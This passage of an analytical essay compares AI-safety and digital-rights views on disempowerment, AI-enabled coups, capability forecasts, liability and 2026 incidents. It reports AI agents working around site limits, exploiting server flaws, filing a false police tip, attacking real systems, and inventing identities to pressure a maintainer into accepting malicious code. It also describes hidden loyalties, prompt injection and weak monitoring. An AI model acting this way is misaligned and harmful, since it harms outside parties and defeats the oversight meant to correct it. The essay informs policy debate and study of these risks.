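*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without a malicious user or a sudden takeover by machines. The lead author, Jan Kulveit, works at Charles University in Prague. The paper argues that governments and markets serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without human work. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and administer the law. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who may refuse orders.

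If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits, and so have less reason to invest in schools or listen to voters. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, who might refuse orders. Once AI systems drafted and applied the laws, citizens would find the laws harder to understand or contest. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against anyone who tried to reverse the trend. People might remain rich for a long time while losing the ability to steer these changes. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land and energy because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

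The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on its taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show what happens when a government stops needing its citizens. Norway complicates their argument because it has stayed democratic despite a vast oil income, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. Institutions may thus outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. The argument would also fail if AI kept assisting human workers instead of replacing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the further assumption that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence.

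Kulveit and colleagues count the discretion of human officials as a protection, but it did little for the parents in the Dutch scandal.

### Seizing power with AI

Someone could also use AI to take power on purpose. In the past, a coup required many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys, and the army might never detect it. Or a few people inside a leading company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves. For any of this to work, AI would have to replace the people whose refusal now stops coups. Courts, rivals and auditors would also have to fail to notice or intervene.

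Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both concern who controls AI systems and whether those in power still need anyone else's consent. They are therefore closer to AlgorithmWatch's complaint about corporations and governments than to the fear of a machine with the wrong aim. Making each system obey its owner wouldn't prevent either outcome, and would make a coup easier. Some remedies for loss of control could also increase these risks, because confining advanced AI to a few guarded laboratories gives more power to the people who run them.

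The overlap with digital-rights groups is limited, because AlgorithmWatch starts from abuses that have already happened, whereas Kulveit, Davidson and their co-authors reason from what AI might one day replace. But the concern extends beyond a few specialists. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a small number of firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". In an interview with Transformer, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complained that the media and the public pay too little attention to how politicians could use AI against their opponents, or how companies could use it to preserve monopolies.

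### Why the field doesn't want to wait

AI safety researchers want limits on AI before there are victims, because the worst outcomes would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Even for lesser disasters, the usual sequence of harm, investigation and new law may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to make good decisions, but if they wait for it, they may decide too late.

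The safety case doesn't require longtermism, and many in the field don't appeal to it. A person who gives no weight to unborn generations can still want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the argument was right. He thought there was a "disturbingly substantive chance" that people alive today would see AI systems permanently disempower humanity.

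The argument about AI is easy to confuse with longtermism because the two share vocabulary. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a phrase from the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord. But the case for longtermism may depend more on the argument about AI than the reverse. As Thorstad notes, longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk weaken their case for putting the far future first.

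### Laboratories, regulation or a halt

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do, largely because they disagree about which of its steps can be prevented. Alignment researchers at AI companies are betting that they can improve training, or that monitoring can contain a model whose training went wrong. One practical reason to work there is that the companies own the most capable models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks. But most such plans are voluntary, and the competition that makes them necessary also gives companies a reason to weaken them.

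Supporters of regulation, such as The Future Society, want the state to remove that temptation. A careful company can't make its rivals take the same care, but a law such as the AI Act can impose the same duties on all of them. PauseAI doubts that either approach will succeed in time and, like MIRI, wants work on superintelligence to stop. On this view, working inside a laboratory can make things worse by helping the company build its next, more dangerous model.

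The companies themselves have begun to talk about slowing down. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic delayed training its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors. That is far less than the open-ended halt PauseAI demands.

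### The charge of speculation

Critics object that the control argument depends on a series of conjectures. If each of six premises is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 26 per cent likely, and Carlsmith's own estimate was far lower. Thorstad adds that the scale of the response from governments and donors calls for a much stronger argument. A digital-rights campaigner might say more bluntly that the victims of a rogue superintelligence are hypothetical, unlike the Dutch parents, whose cases are documented.

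AI safety researchers usually reply that uncertainty is no reason for calm. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist. Thorstad's objections are consistent with her conclusion, because they show gaps in the arguments for danger without showing that the systems would be safe. Defenders can also say that the other routes to harm remain if the control argument fails, since a terrorist could misuse a helpful model even if instrumental convergence is false.

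The charge of speculation is fairer for some steps of the argument than for others. How developers train models is well established, researchers have shown on a small scale that models can learn mistaken aims, and commercial pressure is easy to observe. The argument is speculative mainly in claiming that such a mistake could become severe enough for a system to disempower people, and that nobody would correct it in time.

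The reply from uncertainty gives a legislator a reason to take the risk seriously but no way to choose between an incident-reporting rule and a worldwide halt, which differ enormously in cost. Bengio and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work.

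## How capable AI will become, and which arguments depend on it

A government choosing between an incident-reporting rule and a worldwide halt needs a view on how capable AI will become. The catastrophes that AI safety researchers describe all require systems far more capable than the Dutch tax office's points model, and many digital-rights campaigners have long doubted that such systems are coming. This is the main factual disagreement between the two sides. Some campaigners published their reasons for doubt years ago, so those reasons can be checked against the events of 2026.

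### The sceptics from 2016 to 2025

*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. It argues against Nick Bostrom's scenario of a machine that redesigns itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people. Some of the talk is ridicule, but several of its arguments make claims about how AI works. AI's successes at the time came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and Cegłowski saw nothing in a trained network that a machine could adjust to make itself cleverer, short of retraining on more data. He also thought an AI would need a childhood, learning among people at a human pace, possibly for decades. Finally, he argued that intelligence belongs to a civilisation more than to single minds, giving the example that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make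 a chip again if they were stranded on a desert island.

Another of his arguments supports the other side. He asked how people who can't even build a secure webcam could write flawless values into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. That is a reason to doubt that anyone could make a superintelligence safe, which is what AI safety researchers worry about, but not that anyone could build one.

Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights organisation Access Now launched the website AI Myths in 2020 to correct common errors about AI. Its page *Superintelligence is coming soon* rejects the claim in its title. The page says that all existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system did one task and was typically useless for any other, and that nobody was close to developing general AI. Much of the reasoning comes from the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who argued that human brainpower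 was never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. By this reasoning, progress would be gradual, because people have long used better tools to build still better ones and each gain meets more friction from the world outside the computer. The page concedes that nobody can definitively refute predictions of superintelligence, but adds that nobody can definitively refute predictions of alien overlords either.

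In 2025 a sceptic, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, gave the opening keynote at Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a large annual conference in Brussels. According to the journalist Wendy Grossman's net.wars column *Dangerous corner*, Hildebrandt called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, "based on an incoherent conceptualization" and impossible to test. Grossman herself adds that AGI "probably never will" exist. Hildebrandt said that systems meant to perform any task under any circumstances are "fundamentally unsafe" and that engineers can't design them for safety. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to worry about companies spending billions on trying to build such a system, even if the word AGI is muddled.

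### AI as Normal Technology

A stronger version of the sceptical case doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

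They distinguish four stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and finally organisations have to rearrange their work, training and rules around them. A model might propose promising drugs within days, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

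Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, and they reject scenarios in which it suddenly becomes far more capable. They present this as the median outcome and admit they can't be certain of it. They recommend policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. They think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

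In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". Readers who take the essay *AI as Normal Technology* as proof that AI is overrated have misread it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned people who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might not have understood it.

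Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, where AI automates the research that produces better AI. This qualification sets aside the event that many AI safety researchers fear most, though Narayanan added that he wasn't very worried about it.

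*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. This may be right, but it doesn't refute the essay. A better objection is that slow adoption in hospitals, courts and ministries protects people only from harms that would spread through those institutions. Loss of control could begin inside the company that builds a model, and the company needs nobody's permission to use the model for its own research.

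### What happened in 2026

Sceptics of AI's raw ability have turned out to be wrong about mathematics. By July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* credited AI systems with significant autonomous contributions to research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

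The pace is also new. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that problems on a well-known list posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" 111 times in the twenty months to August 2025, in some cases because old solutions were rediscovered. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. It withdrew three and revised 14 within a day.

Grossman (2026) was willing to bet in *Mathslopapocalypse* that experts would find many more of the papers unreadable and unpublishable. She also asked what mathematics is for if only a computer can use the result. Mathematicians are asking this serious question too, but it is separate from whether AI can solve the problems. AI Myths itself describes the habit of treating a task as a sign of intelligence only until a computer can do it.

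The page's claim that every system is useless outside one task has also proved wrong, since companies now sell single models that do mathematics, write software and summarise legal documents. Cegłowski's prediction that AI would need a decades-long childhood has failed too.

#### AI that speeds up AI research

The doubts about self-improvement are harder to judge. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March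 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, it found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before.

If those guesses are roughly right, Chollet was wrong to think that extra brainpower would make little difference to AI design. Cegłowski was right that developers improve networks by retraining them, but this hasn't stopped the networks from helping with the work. Still, a doubling is far from an explosion, in which each gain would have to bring the next one sooner, over and over. METR's estimate doesn't establish that this is happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's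 July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Kapoor and colleagues would point to the words "well-specified". They see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to check. To test open-ended work, they had AI agents conduct research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. Success in mathematics is easier to check because a computer can verify a formal proof. Both sets of results can therefore be true, and the remaining disagreement is over how much of AI research is open-ended and whether models will learn to do that part too.

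#### Cheaper, but still unreliable

The price of getting an answer of a given quality from a model has fallen steeply, which is quickly removing one obstacle to adoption. Other obstacles, such as liability, habit and the need to retrain staff, don't shrink nearly as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor made a claim about decades, so a few years of falling prices can't refute it.

Cheaper models still make mistakes, and a model's best performance is a poor guide to how often it fails. Kapoor, Narayanan and others have proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard. The gaps AlgorithmWatch found in its election tests are a good reason not to rely on a chatbot on election day, but they are weak evidence about the limits of AI. Candidates and voting rules vary by place and change between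 elections, and chatbots have no equivalent of a proof checker to verify their answers about them.

### The forecasters' record

Forecasters on the AI safety side have also made confident predictions that were wrong, or that they at least later revised. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research in 2027 and soon surpassing people altogether. In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had.

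The year 2027 hasn't come yet, so nobody can check the scenario against events. This group has already moved a central date by about three years within eight months. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but an EU law takes years to negotiate, so legislators can't tie it to a date that moves that fast.

Loi and colleagues note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed AGI was achievable in 2025. AGI was not achieved that year, at least by any widely accepted definition. Carlsmith's 2021 claim, which concerned only what would be feasible by 2070, has held up better.

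The sceptics are harder to prove wrong than the forecasters because they gave almost no deadlines, and a claim like "not close" can stay true for a long time. Their specific claims about what AI systems could do have mostly been wrong. The forecasters have been right about the direction but erratic about the timing.

### Forecasts and inevitability

AlgorithmWatch objects more to the political effects of forecasts than to any particular date. Loi and colleagues call the fault technological determinism. People assume that AGI will exist, with some probability, and then let that assumption limit every other policy choice, although policy could itself promote or prevent AGI. They then debate how to align a superintelligence that is supposedly on its way, and stop discussing what kinds of AI they want, built by whom and under what constraints.

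One of their examples is a claim by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that current trends in AI would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. Another is Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

Part of this objection is sound, because a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In her column on CPDP, Grossman suggests that the large sums being invested in AGI make politicians take the idea seriously, and that this probably led to the EU's plans to "simplify" its digital rules. A government that believes it can't leave the AI race may well drop safeguards to develop AI faster.

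But "AGI is coming" can mean either that AGI will arrive if nobody intervenes or that it must arrive whatever anyone does. Climate scientists make the first kind of claim when they project warming under current policies, and they usually hope to be proved wrong. *AI 2027* also makes the first kind of claim, since people decide to slow down in one of its two endings. So does the sentence from MacAskill and Moorhouse, which describes what would have to stop without claiming that nobody could stop it. Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of determinism in a pessimistic tone, but its title is a demand that "we" shut AI development down, which would make no sense if he considered it unstoppable.

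The charge fits some company leaders better. They describe AGI as an engineering problem that is being solved, though they are among the few people who could decide not to build it. The charge also fits some people who justify working on safety inside a leading laboratory by arguing that somebody will build AGI anyway. Their reasoning assumes that AGI is inevitable, and AlgorithmWatch is right to ask where that assumption comes from.

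Kapoor and colleagues use the word determinism for a different belief, that superintelligence would overcome every legal, professional and organisational obstacle. They find it among AI executives and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics. Separating "will" from "must" doesn't refute this belief, because someone can think that people are free to prevent superintelligence but could do little about its effects once it existed. PauseAI's demand for a halt rests on roughly these two beliefs, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second.

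The objection also gives no reason to think AGI is unlikely. Loi and colleagues write that the future of AI will be settled "in parliaments, workplaces, and communities". If so, parliaments must also decide about the most powerful systems, and to do that in time they need someone to tell them what will probably happen if they do nothing.

### Which digital-rights claims need AI to stay weak

Further progress in AI would most weaken the claim that general AI is too remote to deserve attention. A group that dismissed existential risk for this reason in 2020 needs another reason now. It could argue, for instance, that the control argument fails at a later step or that institutions will adapt in time, but it would have to defend those claims separately.

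Complaints about errors weaken more slowly, as companies fix the errors. AlgorithmWatch's election tests are useful for as long as chatbots mislead voters, but they can't support a permanent case against chatbots. If the next model gets the date of birth in noyb's complaint right, the complaint about accuracy disappears, but a model that reliably states personal facts about millions of people raises a worse privacy problem. Amnesty's claim that the data needed to predict fraud well will never exist could also prove wrong, because a better model may extract more from the records authorities already hold. Its argument about discrimination is safer, because even a very capable model would be using records that reflect whom officials chose to check.

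Claims about accountability don't depend on how capable AI becomes. The Dutch parents needed an explanation, an appeal and an official with the power to put things right, and they would have needed them just as much if the model had been excellent. A review on the legal website Jotwell of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or environmental damage, whether today's models or stronger future ones cause them. Digital-rights groups can therefore keep most of their legislative programme whether they accept the fastest forecasts or the slowest.

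The case against surveillance gets stronger as AI improves. For most of history, the police or an employer could collect more letters and recordings than their staff could read, which protected the people whose files stayed unopened. A machine can now read all of it cheaply. Cegłowski warned in 2016 that systems that improve with more data give their makers a reason to collect as much as possible, in as raw a form as possible. That warning has held up much better than his arguments about self-improvement.

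So does the case against concentrated power. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions, but a member of the European Parliament who wants to check the reasons behind them has to take the word of two private American organisations.

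## What it means to say that an AI system acts

The two sides tend to describe an AI system differently even when they have the same facts about it. AI safety researchers write that a model decided, tried or deceived. Many digital-rights campaigners think those verbs excuse the company that built the model, ran it and profits from it. Much of the misunderstanding comes from the word "agent", which means one thing in law and ethics and another in AI research.

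### Two meanings of "agent"

In law and ethics, an agent is someone who can answer for what they do. They can understand a rule, have reasons for breaking it, and owe an apology or damages afterwards. The law extends this to companies, which own money that a court can seize. A chatbot owns nothing, so suing it would be pointless.

AI researchers call a system an agent if attributing goals to it is the best way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. In the usual example, a good chess player can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win, while nobody can predict it by tracing currents through a chip. The method works whether or not the program wants anything in the way a person does. It adds nothing for a thermostat, because anyone who knows the setting can already predict what will happen.

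The Dutch tax office's points model was not an agent in either sense. Saying "the system selected this family" only hid the role of the officials who had approved its risk factors. People who learned about AI from such cases have good reason to be suspicious when a company says that its model did something by itself.

Yet people can say that an AI system did something harmful without holding the system responsible. When a dog bites a postman, people say that the dog bit him and expect it to bite again, but they make the owner pay. The owner is in a worse position if he already knew that the dog attacked postmen. Similarly, a company that publishes research on its models' bad tendencies will find it harder to claim that it didn't foresee the harm they caused.

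### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

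A digital-rights campaigner would probably say that Anthropic gave a program access to random live websites, allowed it to submit forms, and took almost twelve weeks to tell the police what the program had sent them. This account explains how the program could write to a police force and who owes the police an apology. The police department took much the same view when it said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. On this view, companies should run such exercises on copies of websites, have a person approve anything sent outside the company, and report mistakes quickly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic did cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

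But this description doesn't show whether the same model would do the same thing in a customer's browser. Anthropic can't cut off web access there, because that access is what the customer is paying for.

AI safety researchers would start from the model's tendencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the false tip under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, alongside three other categories. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says most of this behaviour is "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. If that is right, people can expect Claude to treat other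 restrictions the same way, and the remedy is to change the training, which Anthropic says it is doing.

Persistence explains the link-shortening better than it explains the tip. Fortune's report doesn't mention any restriction that blocked Claude on the police site. Claude may have just completed the exercise it had been given, treating the murder inquiry page like any other page with a form. The safety description also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose live websites, or why the police had to wait until October.

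Press coverage added a third claim. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as "posing as a person" who might know something, which implies that it intended to deceive. The submission alone is poor evidence of that intention, because anyone who fills in a tip form claims to have information. Neither the campaigner's argument nor the safety researcher's depends on an intention to deceive.

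The two sets of remedies are compatible, and Anthropic used some of each. Limiting access only works if a company knows which of its systems are connected. Anthropic had already lost track of this, and a company that can do so also needs models that stop by themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed some of the runs that had been online. It then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

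### Both vocabularies can supply an excuse

Ahmed (2026) argues in *'Going rogue'* that phrases such as "going rogue" and "escape" suit AI companies, because human responsibility seems to fade if the public thinks the systems act on their own. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who says such language makes the challenge of control "much harder than it already is", and the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, deployer, business client and end user each say someone else is responsible.

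Air Canada made this excuse when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. In Crawford's shell game, by contrast, people and companies pass the blame to one another, and none of them has to claim that the machine has a mind.

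A company can also excuse itself by denying that its model has goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic, writing to the US Congress, attributed the break-ins to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. Blaming a misconfiguration is attractive because an engineer can correct it quickly, whereas a model with a dangerous tendency may not be fit to sell. AI safety researchers are as suspicious of companies that blame only a configuration error as campaigners are of those that say the AI decided.

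The mechanical explanation is testable in this case. If Claude attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated, it should have stopped once it had reason to think otherwise. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, its more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The misconfiguration therefore explains how Claude reached the systems but not why it carried on. Seth told the BBC that in "the Anthropic case" the agents did exactly what people had told them to do. That is only partly true of these exercises, because people had told Claude to attack a target but not to attack one that might be real.

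Anthropic now calls the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models stayed within their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

Researchers sometimes make claims about a model that they don't need in order to predict its behaviour. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a model that "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The behaviour Anthropic wants to measure includes altered records and hidden code changes, which an investigator can find without knowing whether the model has motivations. Campaigners are right to object to the claim about motivation, but such language is hard to avoid altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* denies that the cause was "a model deciding to break out", but soon afterwards explains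 that the environment lied to the model and the model believed it.

### Whose agent is it?

In everyday English, an agent is also someone who acts for somebody else, as an estate agent does. Companies sell AI agents in this sense, as assistants that will book a customer's flights and answer the mail. At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari questioned whom these assistants work for. *AI Agent, AI Spy* (Tiwari and Whittaker, 2025) argued that building agents into operating systems and browsers turns fairly neutral software into "goal-oriented infrastructure" controlled by the companies that develop it. Whittaker and Tiwari used the safety researchers' word "goal", but they meant the goals of companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

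Their argument starts from how much information an agent needs. LeVasseur (2026), in a summary also titled *AI Agent, AI Spy*, explains that a narrow task requires little, whereas a "robot butler" that can do anything requires nearly everything about its owner. To arrange a dinner with friends, for instance, it would need the owner's calendar, contacts, messages and credit card. The speakers' main example was Recall, a Microsoft feature that keeps a searchable "photographic memory" of what a user does on a computer.

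End-to-end encryption doesn't protect messages from a tool like Recall. It protects a message on its way between devices, but the receiving device has to decrypt the message to display it, and the operating system can then capture the text by taking a picture of the screen. Signal resorted to a copy-protection feature to keep its window out of Recall's pictures, which Tiwari and Whittaker consider unsustainable. The stored pictures also give a thief one place to find a person's messages, bank details and health data. Attackers may not need to break in. In an attack known as prompt injection, they hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them and send out private data.

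Whittaker also doubted that agents would work well enough to justify the access. In LeVasseur's account of the calculation, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 30-step task only about 21 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is correct if one mistake ruins the task and the agent never detects its mistakes. The result is also very sensitive to the success rate per step. At 99.9 per cent, the agent would complete the same task 97 per cent of the time. The privacy argument doesn't depend on this calculation, and people would probably give a reliable agent even more access than an unreliable one.

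The speakers' outline proposes four remedies. App developers should be able to mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out by default. Users should be able to grant or refuse agents access app by app. Companies should disclose in plain language what their agents read. The law should protect researchers who attack these systems to find their weaknesses. Pressure from such researchers and an angry public has worked at least once, when Microsoft redesigned Recall.

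An AI safety researcher has reason to dislike the same permissions. An agent with a user's passwords, payment details and messages could do a lot of damage if it pursued a task in ways the user never approved. Keeping it out of most apps would limit that damage, whatever caused it.

An agent that does exactly what its maker intends could resolve the safety researchers' worry and leave the privacy worry in place. For Tiwari and Whittaker, such an agent is still a spy if the maker intends to collect everything. Aligning it with the developer's aims would not fix this and might make the surveillance more efficient. Running the agent on the user's own device, with no connection to its maker, could solve much of the privacy problem, but it would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong files. Tiwari and Whittaker call Recall an "existential threat" to the privacy that apps like Signal promise,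 but they do not mean existential risk in the safety researchers' sense.

### How dangerous is goal-directed misbehaviour now?

The best support for the safety researchers' vocabulary comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

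In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Ahmed quotes the institute as saying it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, without specific prompting" in the real world.

A campaigner can fairly point out that the institute had connected the agent to the internet, which it no longer does as standard. But internet access alone wouldn't lead anyone to expect the agent to invent people. Attributing a goal to the system explains the fake identities as steps towards getting the code approved. The testers still set the overall task, however. The theory of misaligned goals predicts that more advanced systems will have aims nobody assigned, which is different from pursuing an assigned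 task by forbidden means. The figure of nine in 43 comes from one hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, so it can't serve as a rate for ordinary use.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models' misalignment is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, partly because the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The argument also relies on monitoring and other safeguards. However, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

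In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

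This was a fairly light review. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The reviewers' agreement is based on an informed reading of the company's own evidence rather than on separate measurements.

The review supports neither side's simplest position. METR's best guess is that AI systems do not already threaten humanity, but anyone who calls goal-directed misbehaviour science fiction has to explain the invented identities. METR's guess also depends mostly on the systems' limited capabilities, which companies are working hard to extend. Better measurement would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies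 publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

### Who answers under EU law

The EU has mostly avoided the philosophical question. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" required to compensate for any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

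The AI Act defines an AI system partly in the researchers' terms, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". But it places all the duties on people and organisations. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must follow the instructions and appoint competent people to oversee it.

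If the murder site had belonged to a European police force, Anthropic could not have shifted responsibility to anyone else, since it both built the model and ran it. But the Act would probably not have obliged it to tell the police. A general web agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, and a tip in a spam folder is unlikely to count as a "serious incident", which under the Act involves something like death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

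The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI made the decision.

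The model's tendencies can also matter as evidence in court. A court has to decide what safety the public is entitled to expect, and that may depend on whether the model tends to get around restrictions. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though not every country keeps this defence. Experts would then argue about the same things that METR and Cotra discuss, and a company that had published a report on its model's "persistence" would have trouble claiming that the problem was undiscoverable.

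The directive leaves out much of what digital-rights groups care about. It provides compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. The Dutch parents would have got little from it. A proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to claim for some of the excluded harms where someone was at fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

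### What better wording would settle

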